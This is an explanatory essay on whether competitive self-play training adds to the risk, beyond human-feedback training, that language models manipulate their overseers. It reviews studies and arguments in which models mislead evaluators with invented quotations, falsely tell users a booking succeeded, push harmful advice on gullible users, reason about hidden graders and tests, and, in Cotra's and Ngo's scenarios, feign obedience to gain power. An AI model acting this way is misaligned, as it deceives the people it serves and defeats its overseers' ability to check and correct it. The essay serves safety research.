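# Does competitive training add to the risk of AI models manipulating their overseers, given that human-feedback training already rewards modeling evaluators?

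## How human-feedback training and competitive training reward a model

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, some process assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends heavily on which process assigns the reward.

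In human-feedback training (also called approval training or reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's outputs, or from a second model that imitates those judgments. In competitive training, it comes from doing better than another agent. In both, the reward depends on the reactions of another party, who can make mistakes. If training rewards a model for exploiting the mistakes of an evaluator (the person or system whose judgment sets the reward), the model might later exploit the mistakes of its overseers, the people who supervise it and could correct it. Few people in this debate doubt that human feedback carries some of this risk, but they disagree about how much competition adds.

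### Learning from people's comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the source of the standard method. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result was a starting policy, where "policy" means a model considered as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy then generated several answers to each prompt, and contractors ranked them. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the policy toward higher scores.

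Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual formula for fitting the scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to come out ahead. Only differences count: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. So the score contains no separate standard of quality. It summarizes which answers people preferred to which others. (Two answers compared side by side may look like a contest, but neither can affect the other, and the policy later earns a score rather than a win.)

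The optimization step then maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance is a statistical measure called KL divergence and β sets how much drifting costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a learned reward model as an approximation in which the policy can find holes. In the standard version of the loop, one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, and the answer gets one score.

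People are thus less directly involved in RLHF than the name suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses the term for reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model, with no new human labels. Developers do bring people back between rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that production teams rarely run the pipeline just once and instead keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A policy that came to model its evaluator could therefore model the scoring network, the raters behind it, or both.

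In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an output is correct, how people rate it in limited time, and the training reward that imitates those ratings. For one experiment, on programming, they first watched how people checked code. These people wrote only a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. After training, a new round of human evaluators, with ten minutes per program, approved the model's code 14.3 percentage points more often, though its correctness barely improved.

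### Answers that a program can check

Ordinary post-training now takes reward from programs as well as from human judgment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's output. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs unit tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose final reinforcement-learning stage uses only such checks, because every prompt in the training set allowed one and a separate reward model would have added noise.

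Most open-ended requests can't be checked automatically, so developers use RLHF alongside RLVR. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as essential to frontier training and adds that reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to RLVR, still go through a great deal of RLHF. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, combined the two. An automatic check is also an evaluator, usually called a grader. It can have gaps, since a test suite may miss a bug, but it doesn't reward a confident tone. A realistic "feedback" baseline today includes both human approval and many automatic checks.

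### Learning from an opponent

Kuhn Poker is a two-player game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on this game, along with tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation. In self-play, one network plays both seats, and a prompt tells it which seat it occupies. On each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move, and the game program updates the position. The seats receive rewards only when the game ends. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw, so the rewards always sum to zero. The algorithm then makes the winner's outputs more likely and the loser's less likely, in the same network.

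Many games favor one seat, so the researchers keep a running average of the reward for each seat in each game and subtract it from the reward. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%, its average is 0.2, so a win counts for 0.8 and a loss for −1.2. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extended the method to hundreds of machine-written game variants, explains that the two seats need separate treatment because the reward averaged over both is zero whatever the model does, which leaves nothing to maximize. The update therefore takes each seat in turn as the learner and treats the other's moves as part of the environment. Training pushes the model to beat its current self, so its opponent improves as it does.

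Liu and colleagues measured that effect. Throughout self-play, the model won only 51 to 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. They took this as a sign that it had found the opponent's fixed weaknesses. A reward model resembles the fixed opponent in one respect, because it does not change between refittings.

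Competitive training covers some games that constantly let a player profit from an opponent's false beliefs and others that hardly ever do. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board, so the most either can get wrong is the other's plan. Poker and negotiation hide information, as do the social language games in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), where each player receives private information, sees only part of the situation, and makes moves by writing free-form sentences. This partial observability gives a player the chance to profit from what the other wrongly believes.

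Self-play produced some reasoning that is explicitly about the opponent. In one Kuhn Poker sample from Liu and colleagues, the model's reasoning describes the other player as having held strong cards or bluffing a lot, and proposes betting with a jack to exploit that player's readiness to call. This is poor poker because a bluff fails against someone who calls, but it is still reasoning about another player's tendencies in order to profit from them.

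### Three things a reward might build

Suppose three students sit the same exam. The first has always written neatly, and the examiner gives neat scripts higher marks, whether or not the student knows it. The second has learned that this examiner likes short answers that open with a definition, and writes them that way. The third does not understand one of the steps in a proof, knows that the examiner skims that part, and words it to hide the gap.

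All three students gain extra marks, and nobody could tell from the marks alone how each one earned them. The neat writer has a habit that happens to please the examiner. The student who studied the examiner's tastes is doing verdict prediction, which means anticipating how an evaluator will rate an output. The student who hides the gap is doing belief exploitation, which means gaining reward by creating, maintaining or using another party's false or incomplete belief.

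The differences show when the examiner or the way they grade changes. If a new examiner doesn't care about neatness, the neat student still writes neatly, while the student who studied the old examiner switches to whatever the new one likes. Hiding the gap in the proof no longer works if the examiner announces that they will read every line carefully. Belief exploitation usually requires some prediction, because the student has to guess what the examiner won't read. But prediction can work without a false belief, as when an examiner who likes definitions gets one and knows exactly what is on the page. Formal models of belief make this distinction more precise.

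*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022), an essay on how AI systems might seize control, compares a future model to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays, an example of verdict prediction. Cotra expects such a model to understand its own situation and incentives in more detail than the student does. She expects it to go from verdict prediction to belief exploitation, using that understanding to deceive its evaluators where deceit earns more reward.

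The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is harder to classify. After training, the model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' tests, and its code became harder to read. This is consistent with belief exploitation, since the evaluators were left with a false belief that benefited the model. It is also consistent with a habit, because training may have favored a style of program that passes simple tests despite its errors, without the network representing any reader. Approval could rise in either case, so higher approval doesn't show which explanation is correct.

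Rewards in games leave the same ambiguity. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRATAGEM* that a reward for winning does not separate habits specific to one game from reasoning that transfers to other tasks. For example, when a player holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet, one policy might fold by rule of thumb, while another might fold after working out that calling always loses two chips and folding loses one. Both receive the same reward.

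### Ability and inclination

Training can change what a model is able to do without changing what it tends to do, and vice versa. A person who takes up poker may learn to bluff well but never lie to a colleague. Someone else may start using familiar persuasion tricks more often because they have begun to work, without learning any new ones.

Lambert's account of post-training gives the second possibility some support. On this view, at least for lighter training recipes, post-training mostly draws out behavior the pretrained model could already produce, and RLVR makes occasionally successful behavior reliable. Pretraining text includes plenty of bluffing, flattery and evasion, so a training method could make a model more manipulative without teaching it anything new about manipulation.

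A model can also show an ability in one setting but not in another. Late in training, Liu and colleagues' models calculated expected values in 78% of the game transcripts the team analyzed but in only 28% of the solutions to mathematics problems, presumably because many of those problems did not call for the method. Similarly, a model that bluffs well in games but never in conversation may not have had conversations that called for bluffing, or it may have a settled tendency to be honest outside games. An overseer could not tell which from the model's record in conversation alone.

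### The risk that competition adds

The disputed quantity is a difference:

marginal risk = risk(feedback plus competition) − risk(feedback alone).

"Risk" means the risk that the finished model manipulates its overseers, and "feedback" means the ordinary mixture of human approval and automatic checks. The two models being compared must differ only in competitive training. The marginal risk, which is the risk that competitive training adds, can be zero even if competition is dangerous on its own, because feedback training may already have produced all the harm that competition would. It could also be negative, meaning that competitive training lowers the risk.

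The choice of baseline can greatly change how much competitive training appears to add, as results on harmless skills show. When Liu and colleagues applied self-play to an untuned base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose by 10.5 points. The gain was 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, and 1.4 points for a model already trained to reason. The comparison is rough because the models differ. The poker results in the same study show a similar pattern. The base model won 21.5% of its Kuhn Poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a model trained by self-play on that game and an ordinary instruction-tuned model each won 48.5%. The self-play model's win rate was therefore 27 points higher than the base model's but no higher than the instruction-tuned model's.

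Adding competitive training to human-feedback training is different from replacing feedback with competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 in 100 models trained only on feedback would manipulate their overseers, compared with 5 in 100 trained only on competition and 9 in 100 trained on both. A researcher who compared competition with feedback would find a rate three points lower and might call competition safer, but a developer who added competition to an existing feedback pipeline would raise the rate by one point. Removing feedback removes the pressure to please evaluators, along with whatever honesty the evaluators had managed to reward, and either change can hide the effect of the opponents. Researchers can separate these effects with a factorial comparison, which trains models with neither method, each alone, and both.

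The baseline must also exclude training against opponents, but Cotra's includes chess, Go, StarCraft and poker among its tasks, sometimes with the game score as the reward. Cotra argues that this whole mixture leads to manipulation, so we can't tell from the argument how much of the danger would remain without the games.

Those who think competitive training adds little risk start from Cotra's premise that human evaluators make systematic errors, so training on their approval already rewards a capable model for working out what they will accept and sometimes for deceiving them. On this view, the model has the skill and the incentive to tailor its behavior to its evaluators before it is trained against an opponent.

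Those who think competitive training adds to the risk argue that it rewards a model for profiting from another party's false beliefs, whereas an evaluator can also reward a model for being right. They think competition can make a model better at exploiting false beliefs, or more willing to do so, than feedback alone would, and that the model could then exploit its overseers' false beliefs.

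## The case that competition adds little

The argument has five steps:

1. In human-feedback training, a model's reward depends on an evaluator's judgment of its output, and only indirectly on how good the output is.
2. Evaluators make mistakes, and many of those mistakes follow regular patterns.
3. An output that fits one of these patterns can earn more than an honest output.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces the better-rewarded output, so it favors models that find and use their evaluators' mistakes.
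5. A model trained in this way has little left to learn from opponents.

If all of this is right, competitive training adds little risk. The first two steps are hard to dispute. Most of the published evidence is about whether training finds and uses evaluators' mistakes, and much less is about what opponents could add afterwards.

Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers, 40% of plainly written wrong answers, and 65% of wrong answers with convincing quotations. A model that writes plainly and knows the right answer half the time wins approval 60% of the time. If it adds convincing quotations to its wrong answers, that rises to 72.5%. To match this with plain writing, it would have to get about 81% of the questions right. Training could raise the reward by either route, depending partly on which is easier for the model to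 find.

### Cotra's account of the training game

Cotra's 2022 essay is an early statement of every step of the argument except the last. It describes an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training can produce a system able to do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only basic safety precautions.

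Alex would learn a lot about its evaluators from its ordinary work. Many of its tasks involve people, and the evaluators' ratings carry information about what they look for, what they don't understand and which biases they have. Alex also does machine-learning research, so it knows how reward signals work. Cotra calls this kind of understanding situational awareness. When the evaluators are wrong about something and Alex knows better, agreeing with them earns more reward than correcting them. Cotra suggests that a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have done better to hide or soften any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

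She calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behavior look as good as possible and knowingly disregards its developers' intentions whenever following them would reduce its reward.

On this account, better evaluators only change the details. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters, Alex gains by finding the mistakes that thoughtful people make. If Magma sets up situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, Alex gains by estimating how likely a given situation is to be a test. And if Magma somehow removed every situation in which deceit earns more reward, honesty would still only earn the same reward as playing the training game.

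This comparison ranks finished strategies by the reward they earn, but training can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. Training also starts from a pretrained model with habits of its own, and honesty might be easier to reach from there. Cotra considers this reply but isn't persuaded, because she thinks it would be risky to bet that training is powerful enough to produce a capable scientist yet falls short in the way most convenient for us. Her worry is reasonable, but it leaves open how often real training finds the deceptive strategy.

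Cotra doesn't discuss what opponents would add, so the fifth step is not hers. It follows from her account only if we also assume that learning to appeal to raters teaches a model most of what it would learn by beating opponents.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues also ran a reading comprehension experiment, which produced a larger effect than the programming one. Each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question and two possible answers. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had to choose an answer and argue for it. In one setup, its reward came from a reward model that imitated people's earlier judgments of such arguments.

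The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the model's answers. These evaluators could read the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct judgment. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the reinforcement learning and 65.1% afterwards, although the model's correctness barely changed. With a second reward model, trained on general preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

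The earlier model often invented evidence that made no sense, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The later model invented statistics and quotations that supported its chosen answer, and defended that answer throughout. Evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether this was due to the evaluators' weaknesses or to reinforcement learning in general, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose much less than before. This supports the view that models learn to mislead because the reward contains human mistakes. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because the true reward on the reading task didn't depend on the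 model's argument. The model had no reason to write a better one, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

These results are old and come from small models, and later work found a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the training program had cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86 to 88% as insufficient. The reward model scored arguments about the stories without being given any of the text, and the model that wrote those arguments was given only the opening.

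In those conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so persuasion was the only way left to increase reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the reading setup with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both models the full story, and had the answering model reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward then rose together over training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. The original pattern, in which reward rises but correctness doesn't, disappeared.

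In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but left the text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain why the first model learned to mislead. The choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

The critique did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Nor did it retrain the setup that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, though that setup's reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming task, the critique found a milder version of the fault, in which the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The training program also capped answers at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that evaluators struggled with.

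Neither team ran the reading experiment that would be most informative about overseers, in which the model reads the whole story and the evaluator sees only part of it. The model and evaluator both lacked the text in the original version and both had it in the repaired version. The programming task comes closer, since the model usually saw the whole problem while its reward depended on only two simple tests. For now, Wen and colleagues' figures show that people can become easier to mislead when the model cannot determine the truth and is rewarded for being persuasive. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in a well-run pipeline.

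### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say it has already caused problems in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. Carroll, a co-author, had helped lead an earlier experiment on user feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They had it converse with users simulated by language models and collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model to imitate the conversations with good ratings and avoid those with bad ones, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

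In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Although the model had no opponent in training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. This is belief exploitation, and theorists call it deceptive inflation when a model makes things look better than they are.

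The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The deception moved somewhere else, as Cotra had predicted it would under better supervision.

The best-known result comes from conversations about personal problems, such as the temptation to go back to drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes didn't describe the users as gullible, as long as some cue marked the group. On standard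 tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored no worse than before training.

In the experiments where every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though exploration was just random sampling from a safety-trained model. This weakens the objection that training can't reward deceptions the model rarely tries.

It is hard to say how large the effect would be with real users, because the experiment used simulated ones. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular paid rater who will judge its answer. It can learn weaknesses that most raters share, but it can't tailor an answer to one person. The experiment therefore supports the case more strongly for companies that train on feedback from their own users than for the standard RLHF pipeline, which relies on paid raters.

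### Thinking about the grader

Human approval is only one part of ordinary post-training, and the most recent evidence comes from another part. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a portion of the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training.

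The authors tracked metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. In one example, the model was told not to use code for a calculation, and it reasoned about whether anyone could detect it if it did. In another, it was given an impossible programming task and reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer.

The researchers gave earlier and later versions of the model a set of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves well when it has a reason not to. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no alignment environments. On tests of engineering ability, that share stayed at zero, so the model had not started to call every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds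 of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't account for the rise. In one task, which tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did matter. The model talked more about evaluation as training went on when the researchers told it that a high score would stop its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

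Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked to. Training seems to have made the model think about oversight more often without improving its ability to recognize it.

More thinking about oversight also didn't always lead to worse behavior. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, reasoning about reward and oversight increased, but the rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. The researchers also found that successful reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by a route the designers didn't intend, stayed very rare across the training environments. These results count against a simple reading of the fourth step.

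Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and o3's release, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible programming task. On the falsified records task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight in that task or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

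### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking, which means a model adjusting its behavior to what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

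The researchers plant a belief in a model and observe what changes. They write many fictional documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, in which a certain claim is true, then train the model further on them until it treats the claim as fact. Putting the claim in the prompt works less well because models may not accept it as true.

Planting a single belief in a model wouldn't be enough to show that it is trying to please graders. Python programmers can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact form called a list comprehension. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or reading so much about them may have made it more likely to write them.

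The researchers therefore train two copies of the same model on opposite stories. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions, and a rival authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies read about both styles and both authorities. If f stands for the chosen feature, here comprehensions, then

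grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, rival opposes it) − rate of f (grader opposes f, rival prefers it).

A model that always follows the grader's preference uses comprehensions 100% of the time in the first copy and never in the second, so its gap is 100 points. A model that always follows the rival's preference has a gap of −100. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit, regardless of either preference, uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the method, therefore treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree.

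When the researchers applied this to successive versions of o3 from its capabilities training, the grader gap tended to grow. Later versions often followed the grader even when the user or developer wanted the opposite. As a control, the researchers also measured gaps between authorities other than the grader, including a fictional European Union regulation. Those gaps stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general.

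Coding style is harmless, so the team tested honesty next. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that graders reward finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. Which documents a copy had learned from had little effect on whether the early version of o3 kept its promise, but a large effect for the late version. The test with the falsified records had the same result.

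To check that the measure works, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to exploit its rewards. The trained version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly. The measure therefore responds to deliberate training in reward hacking, but these results don't show that ordinary training produces a gap of 86.

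There are signs of something similar at another company, Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues cite its report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is evidence that the model represented a grader, but not that it acted to please one.

The coding-style results are weaker evidence for the view that competition adds little than they first appear, because a model that writes comprehensions to please a grader doesn't give anyone a false belief. The honesty tests are more worrying because the model breaks a promise to one party to satisfy another. Even in those tests, the late version of o3 was responding to what it thought the grader wanted, and wasn't necessarily trying to fool the grader.

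It is also uncertain why o3 attends to its graders. The results come from training aimed at capabilities, so they can't show that human approval was the cause. Still, a developer who adds competition today may be starting with a model that has already learned to look for the grader while solving programming and mathematics problems. If so, competition would add less risk than a comparison with approval training alone suggests.

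Even this depends on what the capabilities training contained. OpenAI has not published the full mix of environments, so outsiders can't rule out that o3 played competitive games at this stage. If it did, competitive training could have caused some of the increase.

### Habits that need no model of the evaluator

The case for a small marginal risk assumes that post-training builds evaluator modeling, meaning that the network represents its evaluator and uses that representation to choose outputs. But fixed habits can also produce outputs that please an evaluator. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. This habit earns reward wherever the grader counts only failures, and it doesn't require the model to represent the grader.

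Critics of the reward-seeking account also point to everyday use, where chatbots repeat stock phrases and mannerisms that many readers dislike. When a user complains about one, the model can explain quite accurately why it irritates that user, and then use it again in the next paragraph. A model that was adapting to its reader would stop. It seems more likely that some judge rewarded the phrase in training and the model now produces it by reflex.

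Critics also object to the definition of metagaming, which depends on what lies "outside the story of the task" even though the model has only the text to judge that from. When a question is ambiguous, a careful reader, such as a student in an exam, will ask who wrote it and what answer they had in mind. We would normally call this understanding the question. Some of o3's reasoning about hidden graders may be a similar attempt to interpret a strange request. Defenders of the concept answer that in other cases the model speculates about monitors and rewards that the task doesn't mention.

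Another explanation is that o3 was thinking about its graders but not trying to deceive them. Volunteers in psychology experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly. Language models can make similar guesses because their training data includes a lot about how developers train and test them, and reinforcement learning will strengthen the guessing whenever it leads to better answers.

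Habits can't explain all of the models' behavior. In the contrastive experiments, the two copies behaved differently even though they differed only in what they had read about other parties' preferences. A habit that ignores the grader would have produced no difference. The strongest critics of the reward-seeking account accept this. They claim that models pursue the grader's wishes in situations that look like graded exercises and otherwise fall back on ordinary helpfulness, plus some odd reflexes.

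The experiment by Williams and colleagues is an intermediate case. The model treated gullible users differently from others, so it was certainly detecting differences between users, but it may have learned only two rules, one for each kind of profile. When the researchers let such a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what drove the advice, but it doesn't look much like a settled plan to exploit people.

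Wen and colleagues tested their programming model more directly with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained to please evaluators. That model may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, or it may have had one that the probe couldn't detect.

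The more of this behavior is habit, the weaker the fifth step becomes. A model that pleases its raters out of habit has had little practice working out what someone else believes, so training against an opponent might still teach it a lot.

### How much is left to learn

The last step holds only if approval training brings a model close to the limit of what opponents could teach it. The published results don't show such a limit. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators still rejected about a third of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. OpenAI had already post-trained gpt-oss-120b, yet further training that rewarded hacking raised its grader gap by 53 points. That training involved no opponents, so the result doesn't measure the effect of competition, but it does show that ordinary post-training had left a lot of room for the gap to grow.

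Current feedback also gives models little practice at some kinds of manipulation. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted one or two turns, and when the team tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce much additional harm. The experiments therefore left manipulation that builds up over a long exchange mostly untested. Some evidence also suggests that alignment training makes models worse at predicting what people will do, which would be surprising if that training had brought the skill close to its limit.

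Competition could add substantial risk even if it made a model more skilled at manipulation but no more inclined to it, because a more skilled manipulator succeeds more often. Someone who accepts that competition adds skill could still argue that only inclination matters, and that feedback has already taught the model that manipulation is sometimes rewarded, so an opponent only gives it more practice. That argument would also need evidence that the inclination had stopped growing, and none of these studies compared the same feedback-trained model with and without an opponent.

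## The case that competition trains something different

Most people who think competition adds to the risk accept that evaluators make mistakes and that a model can learn to exploit them in training, but they reject the conclusion that a model trained on feedback has little left to learn from opponents. An evaluator normally wants to judge correctly, while an opponent loses when the model wins. On this view, that conflict of interest changes what training rewards. Opponents also learn, so the model needs a more general skill to keep beating them.

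### What the other party wants

A woman selling her car would accept anything above $6,000, and the buyer would pay up to $9,000. If the buyer knows her limit, he may hold out for $6,200. If he falsely believes someone else has offered her $8,000, he may pay $8,100, which gives her an extra $1,900 at his expense.

Later he asks her to value another car, in which she has no stake, and pays her according to how accurate he thinks her estimate is. Now the easiest way for her to earn the money is usually to give an accurate estimate and show why it is right. She could still pass off a guess as expert judgment, but only while he can't tell the difference, and he would be glad to learn how to tell.

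Human-feedback training mostly resembles the valuation. A model that answers 90% of its questions correctly has something to hide only in the other 10%. In a zero-sum game with hidden information, much of what a player could truthfully reveal would help the other side, so the player has a reason to hide something on nearly every turn. Competition therefore rewards withholding information, whereas an evaluator usually rewards providing it. Competition also rewards planting false beliefs, like the one about the $8,000 offer.

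Competitive training also rewards reasoning about how one looks to the other side. Buyers know that sellers invent rival offers, so a seller who mentions one straight away may sound as if she is bluffing. She might do better to let it slip reluctantly, but to realize this she has to work out what the buyer thinks she is trying to make him believe. A model seldom needs to reason this far to get a good score from a rater who just reads its answer.

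In human-feedback training, deceiving evaluators would earn nothing if they could check everything, but even a stronger poker player can't see an opponent's cards, and optimal poker still includes some bluffing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists information asymmetries and selection pressures among the risk factors in multi-agent systems. Competitive training on games with hidden information combines both risk factors.

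However, evaluators and opponents differ only in degree. When a model's work is bad, the evaluator wants to find out, but the model gets more reward if the evaluator doesn't. Developers who set traps for a misbehaving model, as in Cotra's scenario, give it a reason to work out what they expect it to do. Feedback training therefore already involves some conflict of interest, which grows with how often honest work would score badly.

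### Opponents that learn

A crude trick can keep working on a fixed evaluator. If a reward model overrates convincing quotations, the policy can put them in every answer until the developers retrain the reward model. But an opponent that trains alongside the policy learns to resist a trick after losing to it often enough. The policy then needs another trick, and after enough rounds, according to this argument, it needs a general ability to work out what its opponent believes and how to change it.

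Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, developed a version of this argument in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He asked how developers might train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad cognitive skills like a human's. Such training would need a long series of tasks of suitable difficulty. Opponents supply one automatically because they get harder to beat as the learner improves. Researchers call this an autocurriculum.

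Ngo predicted that the most interesting abilities to emerge from an autocurriculum would be ones the reward function doesn't specify. For example, agents rewarded for gathering virtual food in a shared world compete for it, and they might form coalitions or invent ways to communicate in order to gather more. A safety team that inspected only the reward function would miss these abilities, because nothing in it refers to other agents' beliefs.

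The post also explains why later training might not undo the damage. Ngo imagines an agent that learned to amass resources because this helped in almost every situation it met. Developers then fine-tune it to run a company. The agent could lose its drive to amass resources, or it could keep the drive and conclude that the best way to satisfy it is to look obedient until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires training to remove a goal that earlier training reinforced many times.

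As a remedy, Ngo proposed giving the agents human instructions during the competitive phase and rewarding them for obeying. A commenter objected that agents which already cared about survival and resources might simply learn that obedience was useful to them. Ngo replied that timing could make a large difference, and compared starting obedience training 20% of the way through with starting it 99% of the way through. Another comment described a population that obeys a voice from the sky, in which any agent that can imitate the voice can order the others to bring it food. Competition would then favor agents that forge instructions and agents that distrust them.

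Ngo's point about timing makes his argument harder to apply to current language models. In his scenario, competition fills the long first phase of training and shapes the agent's basic motives. A language model's long first phase is pretraining, and developers who add competition usually do so late, when many of the model's habits are already in place. If early training has the most influence on motives, a short period of competition should change them less than Ngo feared. It could still add skill, and its effects would grow if developers made competition a larger share of training.

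### Did competition make people deceptive, or honest?

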